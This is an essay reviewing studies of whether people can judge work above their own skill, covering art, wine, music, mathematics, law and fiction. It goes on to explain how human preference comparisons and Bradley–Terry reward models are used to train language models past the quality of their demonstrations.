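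ArtPlantae's *The Adult Drawing Process* (2013) explains that one form of misperception is relying on what one knows about an object instead of on how it looks. Someone who knows that a tabletop is rectangular may draw four right angles, even though none are visible from their chair. The same person may see at once that the table they drew looks wrong. They can judge the drawing better than they can produce it, but better control of the hand would not close that gap.

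Sometimes the person lacks the knowledge too. On the cycling site road.cc, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson describes asking people to draw a bicycle. To check that their mistakes were not just poor drawing, she also asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from four alternatives each. Many people who rarely cycled chose wrongly as well. As with the penny, they had seen the object many times without learning how its parts fit together.

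### Telling artists from chimpanzees

These cases concern fairly simple features, such as pitch and shape. Judging art means weighing many features with no agreed standard. Museum visitors often say that a child could have made an abstract painting, and two psychologists tested whether people can tell artists' abstract paintings from children's.

In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011) paired paintings by abstract expressionists such as Mark Rothko with paintings by children, monkeys, apes and elephants. *A child couldn't paint that* (Yong, 2011) reports that the researchers matched each pair for color, line quality, brushstroke and medium, and that 32 art students and 40 psychology students took part. The students said which painting they liked more and which they thought was better. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels such as "artist" and "child",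 and some had the labels reversed.

Winner (2018) reports in *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* that people judged the artist's painting better 65% of the time without labels, 79% with correct labels and 62% with reversed ones. In a follow-up, the researchers told people that one painting in each pair was by a famous artist and asked them to find it. The participants were right 63% of the time.

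A score of 65% on pairs corresponds to a *d′* of only about 0.5. People did better than chance, and reversed labels hardly affected their accuracy, but they still chose wrongly about a third of the time. Formal training made little difference. The art students liked the professional works more often than the others did, but the two groups did not differ in which paintings they judged better.

Simkin (2011), in *Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs*, interpreted these results less favorably for the artists. The art students had favored the artist in 67% of unlabeled pairs. In a classic experiment, people judged 100 grams heavier than 96 grams in 72% of trials, so the artists' lead over the animals was less noticeable than a 4% difference in weight. In chess, a player rated one class (200 points) above an opponent wins about 77% of the time, so by that measure the artists were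 less than one class above the animals.

Simkin's comparison with chess may mistake the viewers' limitations for a similarity between the paintings. The result of a chess game depends on the two players, but the result of comparing two paintings also depends on how well the viewer can judge them, and poor judges will make any two paintings look close. Simkin's argument does show how weak a signal each choice provides. Simkin had found much the same in an online quiz, where about 56,000 people tried to tell abstract masterpieces from Simkin's own fakes and averaged 7.91 out of 12.

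Viewers may also have been detecting something other than artistic quality. When Winner's group asked people to rate the paintings on six qualities, the artists' works scored higher only on apparent intention and visual structure, which any adult might produce. In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea-García and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the famous artists with adults who had no art training and had spent at most two minutes on each painting. Sixty-eight people saw ten of these paintings and ten by chimpanzees, one at a time, and correctly identified the painter's species 69% of the time, which is at least as good as the result with Rothko.

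Part of this success came from surface cues, which are features that often accompany what a judge is looking for but are not part of it. The chimpanzees had used oil paint, sometimes with their fingers, while the people had used water-based paint and a brush. When the researchers evened out the colors and blurred the texture, viewers did somewhat worse but still better than chance. Another group rated the human paintings as more balanced and organized. So people can recognize that somebody planned a picture, which is useful but doesn't show that they can tell which of two Rothkos is better.

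People who can tell two kinds of work apart may still not rank them in the expected order. The British Psychological Society describes research led by Jenny Nissel in which preschoolers distinguished the artists' paintings from those by children and animals, but consistently preferred the paintings by children and animals and called them better. A reward model trained on the preschoolers' choices would learn to distinguish the two kinds, but it would score the artists' paintings lower.

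Averages can also hide large errors on particular works. Behavioral Scientist's *You Can't Ape It* reports that only 12% of participants thought an artist had made a painting by Joan Mitchell, whose work has sold for more than $11 million. Asking more people would not have helped, because when most judges share a mistake, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### How consistent are expert tasters?

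Unlike most of the people in the art experiments, wine judges are connoisseurs. To catch their errors without deciding which wine is best, researchers can serve a judge two glasses from the same bottle. If the judge gives them different marks, the difference cannot be due to the wine.

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested from 2005 to 2008 whether expert judges scored the same wine consistently. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Each year, 65 to 70 judges took part. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% at some point gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

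In a follow-up, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, used a statistic called weighted kappa, which measures a judge's consistency after allowing for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It can be written as

*κ* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

so a perfectly consistent judge scores 1 and a judge who marks at random scores about 0. Hodgson proposed 0.7 as the standard for an expert, which allows 30% as much disagreement as chance would produce. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met it.

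Inconsistency matters because it limits how accurate a judge can be. Suppose a judge compares the same two items twice, without remembering the first choice, and has a chance *a* of picking the better one each time. The probability of making the same choice twice is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

With *a* at 0.65, as in the painting experiment, a judge would repeat 54.5% of their choices, hardly more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A judge who repeats 80% of their choices can be right at most about 89% of the time. But that consistency doesn't guarantee such accuracy, since the preschool children were consistent too.

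The competition was a hard test because judges tasted a long series of wines, many presumably close in quality, and scored each one instead of comparing two side by side. But hard comparisons are also common in AI training, where both outputs may come from the same model. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. That would be expected if experts find it easier to reject bad work than to rank good work, and raters need to rank good work once a model's outputs are all fairly good.

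### Judging musicians by sight and sound

Music competitions test more directly whether people can judge skill above their own level. All the finalists play far better than most listeners ever could, and the jury's decision provides a rough standard for checking listeners' judgments.

Tsay (2013) gave people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical competitions and asked who had won. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most people expected sound to be the best guide. According to *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026), 58.5% chose sound alone when Tsay let participants pick the kind of recording and offered a cash bonus for correct guesses. But people did best with silent video. Professional musicians showed the same pattern as novices.

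Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated the experiment with nine of the ten original sets of clips and found the same effect, but smaller. They then tested new pairs of clips, matching winners with runners-up in one experiment and with contestants eliminated in an earlier round in another. Vogt and colleagues used clips of 16 to 25 seconds from four violin competitions, choosing semi-finalists who had played the same passage and been filmed in much the same way.

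| Who had to be told apart | Chance | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three finalists, 106 novices (Tsay) | 33% | 52.5% | 25.5% | not tested |
| Three finalists, 35 professional musicians (Tsay) | 33% | 46.6% | 20.5% | not tested |
| Three finalists, same clips repeated | 33% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Winner and runner-up, new clips | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Winner and early loser, new clips | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
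| Three semi-finalists, violin | 33% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

The advantage of silent video appears with some clips but not others. It disappeared when Mehr and colleagues chose new excerpts, but returned in the carefully matched violin clips. For ensembles, Tsay (2014) again found that silent video worked best. But Wilbiks and Yi (2022), in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, used the same silent clips and found that 96 novices were right only 35% of the time, which is about chance. Mehr and colleagues point out that the original excerpts may happen to show winners at their most theatrical, or may differ in camera angle or in how enthusiastic the audience looks.

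A correct answer in these experiments means agreement with the jury, which both saw and heard the musicians. In WGBH's *How to Win That Music Competition* (2013), Tsay concludes that the juries gave too much weight to what they saw. If so, viewers of silent video did well because they could predict the jury's mistakes. But Tsay also argues that sight conveys passion, involvement and creativity, which are part of a good performance. Without a standard independent of the jury, the experiments cannot show how much of the visual influence is error. The same problem affects AI training whenever developers test raters by how often they agree with one another, because raters who all favor longer or neater answers will agree very well.

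The professional musicians' 20.5% is odd, because people who hear no difference should get about a third right by guessing. These musicians must have heard something in the clips and ranked the players differently from the jury. Six seconds may be a misleading sample of a whole performance.

The most informative result for the generation–verification gap comes from Mehr and colleagues' comparison of competition winners with early losers. Students heard six seconds of each and picked the winner 68.4% of the time (a *d′* of about 0.7), though presumably few of them could have played as well as even the losers. They were judging above their own level, with no proof to check and no remembered answer to match. However, there were only five pairs, and clips from different rounds might differ in more than the playing.

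When the same researchers paired winners with runners-up, listeners did slightly worse than chance. Most of the audience may be unable to hear the difference between first and second place, at least in so short a time. These listeners could judge performers more skilled than themselves only when those performers were far apart in quality. Chiba and colleagues (2023) made a similar prediction, that sound would be the better guide for pairs far apart in quality and sight for pairs close together. The prediction held for far-apart players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese lute, and for closely matched pianists, but not for the other two combinations.

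### Do people who can do it judge better?

If exposure were all that mattered, performers would judge no better than devoted spectators. The evidence from the music experiments is mixed. Tsay's professional musicians did no better than novices, and in the first two experiments by Mehr and colleagues, people with sharper musical hearing were no better at finding winners. In the violin experiment, professional violinists and violists did better from sound alone, as did people with better perceptual abilities for their level of musical background. But only six of the 104 participants were professionals, so this is weak evidence at most.

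Aglioti and colleagues (2008) made a more direct comparison by showing films of basketball free throws to professional players, to coaches and sports journalists with comparable experience of watching the game, and to novices. The researchers stopped the films at different points, and the participants predicted whether the ball would go in. The players predicted more accurately and sooner than either other group. Their advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hands, so they must have been reading the shooter's body movements.

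The researchers also stimulated the motor area of the brain with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly the muscles responded. Watching free throws increased the response in both the players and the experienced watchers. When a throw was going to miss, only the players showed an additional response at a specific moment. This suggests that people who can perform an action predict how someone else's attempt will end using some of the same brain processes they use to perform it.

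That is good evidence against the idea that watching is always as good as doing, but it has limits. People with an unusually good eye for movement may be more likely to become professional players, in which case their eye would not be a result of playing. The players' advantage also depended on the early cutoff, since anyone can see whether a ball has gone through the hoop. Raters read finished answers, but often the result that matters is still to come, as it was for the people watching the cut-off throw. The rater of the letter to the landlord has to predict whether the boiler will get repaired, and someone who has written many such letters may be better at that.

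The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can master the language of a specialist field without being able to do its work. They call this interactional expertise. People gain it by talking with practitioners over a long period, as Collins did with physicists who study gravitational waves.

Collins and Evans test for this expertise with the imitation game, a version of the Turing test. A judge who has the expertise puts written questions to two hidden people, one who has it and one who is pretending, and tries to identify the pretender. In one game, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions. Of nine physicists who compared the answers, seven could not decide and two took Collins for the physicist. In other games, color-blind people were good at passing as people with normal color vision, since they had grown up among people who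 talk about color all the time. People without perfect pitch were much worse at passing as people who have it.

These results show that someone can learn to discuss a field like an expert without practicing it, but the games did not test whether such a person can rank work in the field. Collins might have explained well what makes a detector sensitive and still have chosen the worse of two designs. The games also suggest that people who judge written answers can be misled, because the physicists were experts and still could not tell from the text which writer could do physics.

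### When the obstacle is the body

Difficulty with execution, meaning that the hand or voice cannot do what the person intends, explains several of the clearest cases in which people judge better than they produce. The child with the plastic fish could not form the sound, the poor singers could not control their pitch, and an untrained listener cannot make their fingers play a violin concerto. Each of them may still perceive the target quite well. A poor singer with good hearing could pick out a tune on a keyboard by trying keys until each note sounded right.

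A similar aid would help someone writing an answer very little, because a person who knows which sentence they want can already type or dictate it. If they prefer a letter they could not have written, it must be because they did not think of its contents, could not find the wording among all the possibilities, or would have needed too long. Evidence from singers and violinists therefore cannot show how large the gap is for written work.

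The effects of exposure are more likely to carry over to judging writing, since most adults have read far more than they have written. But the experiments with paintings, wine and music only modestly support judgment-based training. Untrained people did better than chance when the works differed greatly, and expert tasters often contradicted themselves about the same bottle.

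## How much does judging well depend on skill in the same field?

A person who knows a subject can still produce poor work because they forget something, fail to find a good solution, execute their ideas badly or run out of time. But someone who writes a poor answer about tax law may not know tax law, and would then probably also struggle to choose between two answers about it. If judging takes the same knowledge as producing, the generation–verification gap disappears on the tasks where AI developers most want it, those where people write poor demonstrations because they don't know enough.

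Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to tell whether anyone has done it well. In their example, someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it when writing and will also miss the mistake when somebody else breaks it.

### Grading other people's grammar

The paper is famous for claiming that people with low scores greatly overestimate how well they did. An article in Fortune (2023) argues that the method, which asked people to rank themselves against others, makes this effect look much larger than it is. That objection doesn't apply to a less famous experiment in the paper, in which people judged others.

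In the first part, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they either kept the underlined part of a sentence or chose one of four replacements. Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and graded five other students' tests by estimating how many questions each had answered correctly. Kruger and Dunning then calculated the correlation between each person's grades and the true scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.37 for the bottom-quarter students and 0.66 for the top-quarter students. The bottom-quarter students were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the top-quarter students by about 1.8.

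The test in this experiment was multiple choice, so nobody had to write any sentences. Students took the test by choosing the best of five versions of a sentence, and they graded it by making the same choice again while looking at someone else's answers. The experiment therefore compares one kind of judging with another, and it is unsurprising that people who are bad at one are bad at the other. The weakest students had answered only 9.2 of the 20 questions correctly on average, so if they used their own answers as a key, more than half of the key was wrong. A test of the generation–verification gap would ask people to write sentences and then to choose between sentences by better writers.

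The result still shows that ignorance harms judgment. It also shows that the weakest graders' marks correlated somewhat with the correct marks, although each correlation is a rough estimate because each person graded only five tests.

### Ranking calculus answers without knowing calculus

Jones and Alcock (2013), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, came closer to testing the gap, because their students both wrote and judged answers. First-year mathematics students had 15 minutes to describe an unusual function on one side of paper, explaining, for example, where it was continuous. Over the following week, 193 of them looked at pairs of anonymous answers online and chose the one that showed the better understanding. Mathematics lecturers and postgraduates did the same, as did nine novices, who were social science PhD students who had never studied calculus.

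The researchers turned each group's choices into a ranking of 168 answers and compared the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One group of experts with another | 0.86 |
| One group of students with another | 0.72 |
| Students with experts | 0.77 |
| Novices with experts | 0.64 |

The students' rankings matched the experts' almost as well as the experts' matched one another, even though many students had answered badly themselves. One student complained that at least half the answers they read falsely called the function continuous everywhere, and that people who believed this would probably mark a correct answer wrong. The worry is reasonable, but each ranking combined more than a thousand choices, so the students who knew better could partly make up for those who didn't.

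The novices' result is more surprising because none of them could have answered the question. Whenever they ranked two reasonable answers correctly, they were judging above their own level. In interviews, however, they explained their choices only by how the answers were presented. One novice preferred an answer for its clear diagrams and orderly structure but admitted not really understanding the mathematics. The experts also mentioned presentation, but they noticed mathematical mistakes too, such as the false claim about continuity.

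Novices could judge well from presentation alone if students who understood more also wrote longer and neater answers. Jones and Alcock checked this by ranking the scanned pages by file size, a crude measure of how much a student had written. File size had a moderate correlation of 0.45 with both the professional mathematicians' ranking and the novices' ranking.

File size doesn't explain all of the agreement between novices and experts. The standard way to remove its influence is to calculate a partial correlation, which here is

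(0.64 − 0.45²) ÷ (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.55.

Some of what remains probably comes from other surface cues, such as layout and diagrams, which file size hardly reflects. Some could come from ordinary reading skill, since a reader who knows no calculus may still notice that an explanation contradicts itself. The interviews suggest that presentation mattered more.

A judge who relies on surface cues can therefore agree with experts as long as those cues accompany quality, as they did in these handwritten answers. That agreement doesn't show that the judge would still agree with experts about a poor answer that was long and neat, and a model trained on such judgments may learn to write answers like that.

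### Telling surface from substance

Researchers can find out what judges rely on by separating the surface of a problem from its substance. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on slopes or things that rotate. The PhD students grouped problems by the law needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike.

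Both groups sorted the problems in nearly the same way when asked to do it again, so the undergraduates had a consistent but shallow system. The undergraduates were also faster the first time, taking about 30 seconds per problem compared with 45 for the PhD students.

For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 problems in which the objects varied independently of the physical laws needed to solve them. Two were identical except for the final question, which changed the law required. One undergraduate sorted the problems entirely by appearance, and labeled two of them "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although solving them required the conservation of momentum. A physics professor put all but one of the 20 problems in the group the researchers intended. A fourth-year physics student sorted by physical law but split the groups according to the objects involved,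 such as whether a problem had a spring in it.

These people sorted problems and did not judge solutions, but a rater with the undergraduate's understanding could easily prefer a solution that uses the wrong law if it repeats the question's wording. Expertise reduces this risk but does not remove it. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, 1989) found that experts judged mostly by the underlying physics but still did clearly worse when problems were similar on the surface.

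Mathematical proofs are a harder test of the idea that people can check what they could not find, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates, all training as mathematicians or mathematics teachers, four short arguments written by other students. Each was meant to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*, but only one did. The undergraduates were about as accurate at judging which arguments were proofs as if they had guessed.

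The students tended to focus on surface features. One argument contained errors in passages that had no bearing on whether it proved the theorem, but some students thought those errors were important. Readers can also easily overlook a flaw in the overall logic of a proof. To prove that *n* is a multiple of 3 whenever *n*² is, someone might assume that *n* is a multiple of 3 and show that *n*² must be one too. Every line would be correct, but the argument would prove the converse of the theorem.

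This seems to conflict with the experiments on the Linda puzzle, in which most people who saw the invalid argument rejected it. But that puzzle relies on knowing what it means to be married, which everyone already knows. To check even a short proof, a reader has to know what counts as a proof and which steps need support.

Checking a proof can also involve some proving. Selden and Selden point out that readers often have to work out steps the writer skipped, and that writers check their own steps as they go. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians reading proofs and found that they sometimes constructed rigorous proofs of their own, and at other times reasoned informally or tried examples.

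However, Selden and Selden also say that writing a proof generally requires more ideas to come to mind at the right time than checking one does. A reader who is given the main idea only has to fill in the smaller steps. This suggests a partial answer to the worry that judging takes the same knowledge as producing. The two share much of that knowledge, so a rater who lacks the basic concepts will judge badly. But a rater who has the concepts can still recognize a correct proof they would never have found, because the writer has already found the main idea.

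### Why comparing is easier than marking

The way researchers ask for a judgment also affects how good it is. In the calculus study, people chose the better of two answers instead of marking each one, and the researchers built a ranking from many such choices. This method is called comparative judgment, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone laid its foundations in 1927. *Validity objections to comparative judgement* (Jones, 2024) gives the example that people are poor at saying how many degrees it is in a room, but good at saying whether it is colder inside or outside.

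The usual way to turn choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every piece of work a score. If two pieces have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a judge prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

When two pieces have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the judges' choices. Pieces that nobody compared directly can still end up on the same scale, because judges compared each of them with others. A judge's strictness also doesn't affect the scores. A harsh marker might give two essays 40 and 50 where a generous one gives 70 and 80, but both prefer the same essay.

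In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) tested how much comparison itself contributes to peer assessment. Students aged 13 to 15 at three schools assessed the same 24 answers to a question about fractions. About half compared pairs of answers, and the rest rated each answer from 0 to 100.

| | Comparisons | Ratings from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between schools | 0.86 | −0.02 |
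| Correlation with experts | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with older writers' predicted exam grades | 0.72 | −0.03 |

The students' ratings were almost worthless, but the students had unusually little guidance. They were given a slider and told only what 0 and 100 meant, and Jones and Wheadon say they don't consider the task a stand-in for ordinary marking. They cite an earlier study in which students with detailed criteria gave grades that correlated at about 0.9 with their teacher's. An expert also did much better with the slider than the students did, giving ratings that correlated at 0.70 with other experts' comparisons. So comparing seems to help most when the judges have little experience and no criteria.

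Comparing did not give the students knowledge they lacked. Each had a slip of paper showing the correct order of the fractions, and the schools' lowest mathematics classes did not take part.

Adults benefit from comparing too. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), online workers graded short answers correctly 73% of the time when they put each answer in a category and 86% when they compared answers. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. This supports training reward models on preference comparisons instead of marks, at least where raters would otherwise have to invent their own scale.

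### What a reliable ranking leaves open

The main critics of comparative judgment don't deny that it produces consistent rankings. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, question whether its supporters have shown why the rankings should be valid. Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples, but a judge who has just finished a second long essay may no longer remember the first one clearly. The psychologist Donald Laming, whom supporters often quote, argued that people are better at comparing than at rating, but he did not claim that they compare well.

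Kelly and colleagues dispute some supporters' claim that a ranking is valid because it combines the views of experts. They argue that researchers seldom define an expert and sometimes remove judges who disagree with the rest. They also describe a study of answers about a chemistry experiment, in which teachers valued scientific explanation and students valued factual recall. Both groups' rankings were highly reliable (0.87 for the teachers and 0.89 for the students), so the reliability figures did not reveal that one group was rewarding the wrong thing.

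Jones accepts that researchers should define expertise more clearly and should rarely remove judges. But he disagrees that they have simply assumed the rankings are valid, because studies have compared the rankings with test results, school grades and features of the answers. He also argues that non-experts often look good because researchers collect many more judgments from them, which makes the rankings more reliable.

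That is probably true in general, but it doesn't explain why the novices ranked calculus answers so well. Jones and Alcock used 1,217 choices from each of five groups, one of novices, two of students and two of experts. The novices therefore had no advantage in numbers, but their agreement with the experts still reached 0.64.

When applied to AI training, the critics' strongest point is that a preference comparison records which output won but not why. A student who loses marks under a marking scheme can see the reason and appeal, but developers can't tell from a comparison whether the rater followed the argument or liked the headings.

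### Lawyers and the longer answer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on professional work. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 tasks of the kind large law firms do, such as summarizing restrictions on a client or revising a clause in the client's favor. They told the model to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level, which let them vary quality without using either method to define it. The instructions covered six attributes, including precision, depth of analysis and willingness to take a position.

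Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the results. On some tasks they compared answers in pairs. On others they scored each answer with a task-specific rubric, in which legal experts had listed the features that earn or lose points.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favored the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation of combined ranking with intended ranking | 0.908 | 0.150 |
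| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The comparisons were more accurate than the rubrics and took less than half the time. The rubrics may have failed partly because they did not measure the qualities the researchers had varied. On about three-quarters of the criteria, a better and a worse answer earned the same points.

A ranking that combines many choices can be very accurate even if single choices are often wrong. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each choice is right 67% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Developers rely on the same effect when they train a reward model on many imperfect comparisons. But as with the Joan Mitchell painting, combining judgments doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share, such as being swayed by the same surface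 cue.

The most obvious cue in this study was length. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Someone who knew no law could have scored far higher than the lawyers by always picking the longer answer, so the lawyers clearly weren't following that rule. To find out how much length influenced them, the researchers brought 12 of them back for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it. The share of choices favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

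Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length, *L*, and a part due to everything else, *Q*. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it:

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703
0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

This gives an *L* of about 0.13 and a *Q* of 0.07. If length had been balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer only 57% of the time. Because only 12 lawyers took part, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

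Length sometimes reflects substance, since a longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. Rewriting the weaker answers at greater length may have made them better, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the change was bias. It does show that experienced professionals' choices can depend heavily on length, which a model can easily add.

### Trained readers and general readers

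It is less clear what counts as a mistaken judgment of fiction than of a legal memo, which lawyers can check against the documents it describes. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, October 2025) reports how two kinds of reader judged passages of up to 450 words, written in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Current or former students of leading American graduate programs in creative writing, 28 in all, wrote the human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the AI passages from the same instructions and sample passages that the writers received. Companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones.

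The same 28 writers judged pairs made up of one human and one AI passage, though never their own work, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. Nobody knew which passage was which. For quality of writing, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13. The general readers preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82. (Further training the model on a particular author's books brought the trained readers round to the AI as well.)

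Those odds ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Each one divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]².

By this formula, trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. The groups leaned in opposite directions, but neither was close to unanimous.

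The trained readers also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. Two trained readers would choose the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

One interpretation is that the general readers made mistakes. Trained readers were less likely to choose passages that detection software identified as AI writing, and clichés accounted for part of that effect. People can recognize a cliché only if they have seen it before, so the trained readers may have noticed a real fault that others missed. This fits Hume's requirement that a critic should have compared many works. A phrase that pleases a rater once may also annoy someone who sees it in every answer, and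 a rater who sees one pair at a time has little chance to notice the repetition.

The other interpretation is that the two groups wanted different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary. The trained readers had written the human passages and had similar schooling, so some of their agreement may reflect shared taste. Professionals don't always agree about quality either. When Kruger and Dunning asked eight comedians to rate jokes for another of their experiments, one comedian's ratings had so little in common with the others' that the researchers excluded them.

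Low agreement fits both interpretations, because careless readers would disagree with one another and so would readers with firm but different tastes. Asking the same readers to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish the two, as it did with the wine judges, since readers with firm tastes would repeat their choices and careless readers often wouldn't. Even then, somebody would have to decide whose taste should count. A parent's preference may be the right standard for a bedtime story, but the trained readers are a better guide for a manuscript that has to impress an editor.

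Either way, the choice of raters affects what a model learns. A reward model based on the general readers' choices would slightly favor AI's existing style, while one based on the trained readers' choices would push the model away from it. The trained readers could also write the passages they preferred, so they are not a clear case of people judging above their own level.

### Choosing the best of one's own ideas

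If judging were much easier than producing, people should be good at picking the best of their own ideas. They could think of many and keep only the good ones, much as developers can have a model write many answers and keep only the best. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2010) tested this in *The selection of creative ideas after individual idea generation*. When participants used their own criteria to select their best ideas, they favored feasible and desirable ideas over original ones, so their selections were not especially creative. When the researchers told them to select creative ideas, they chose more original ones but were less satisfied with their choices.

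People seem to pass over original ideas more because they prefer something else than because they can't recognize originality. They could find more original ideas when asked to, which suggests that the instructions are part of the problem. A rater asked to pick the "better" of two outputs may likewise notice that one is more original and still choose the safer one.

People also favor their own work. Jones and Alcock report that the software in the calculus study showed a student their own answer beside someone else's 29 times, and the student chose their own every time. By contrast, people in the experiment on selective laziness often rejected their own arguments when they thought they were someone else's. Raters who judge a model's outputs don't have this bias.

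*Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (Berg, 2016) compared how accurately circus creators, such as performers, and managers, whose job includes choosing acts, predicted the success of new acts with audiences. The study included 339 circus professionals and checked their predictions against the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators were more accurate than managers about other people's novel acts, but no more accurate than managers about their own.

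Creators may differ from managers in other ways, so Berg also ran a laboratory experiment. It suggested that creators judge better partly because they generate ideas as well as evaluate them, whereas managers concentrate on evaluation. Practice at producing work can therefore improve judgment even when the judge's own work isn't the best available. For new kinds of creative work, this is a reason to hire raters who also write, and to have them judge outputs they did not write.

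## How can comparisons carry a model past the people who wrote its examples?

A single preference comparison is weak evidence of quality, but developers can use many of them to train a model that writes better than the people whose answers it first learned from.

### From imitation to selection

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, or answers written by people. The training makes every demonstration more probable, whether it is good or bad. Suppose forty people write one demonstration each. Some are skilled, some rush, and some of the skilled ones are having a bad day. A model that imitates them perfectly will produce good and bad answers in the same proportions as they did, so its average answer will be only as good as the average demonstration.

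Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation also does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as a synonym for a word in the demonstration.

Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons to get past these problems when they trained models to summarize posts from the website Reddit. They started with a model that had learned from human-written summaries, and then followed three steps:

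1. They collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, and asked people to choose the better of two.
2. They trained a reward model to predict those choices.
3. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

They could then collect summaries from the improved model and begin again.

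The model already produces summaries of varying quality, and training on the scores makes the better ones more common, so nobody has to write a better summary. After a few rounds, the quality it once reached one time in a hundred may be typical, and its best summaries may be better than any it wrote at the start.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of models, describes the same shift. Meta's developers had expected to prefer demonstrations, but found that reinforcement learning gradually removed the worst answers and raised quality across the whole distribution. They argue that a model that only imitates is limited by the writing ability of the best annotators, while people can still compare answers they could not have written themselves. Their only support for the second claim is an analogy with people who appreciate art but cannot make it, and the evidence on art is mixed.

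### How choices become scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to rank students' work. The model assumes that the more one answer outscores another, the more likely a rater is to prefer it. In the classroom studies, a computer calculated a separate score for each piece of work. A reward model instead learns to calculate a score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

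For each choice, the reward model's penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to that choice. If the model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, that probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible.

The scores can capture differences too small for any one rater to judge reliably. A lead of 0.2 points means raters prefer the better answer 55% of the time. A single rater is then almost as likely to be wrong as right, but the lead can be detected if 550 out of 1,000 raters choose the better answer.

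How many choices this takes depends on how close the two outputs are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers someone who wants a 90% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If a share *p* of raters prefer the better output, and δ = *p* − 0.5, the number of independent choices needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 2.63 ÷ δ².

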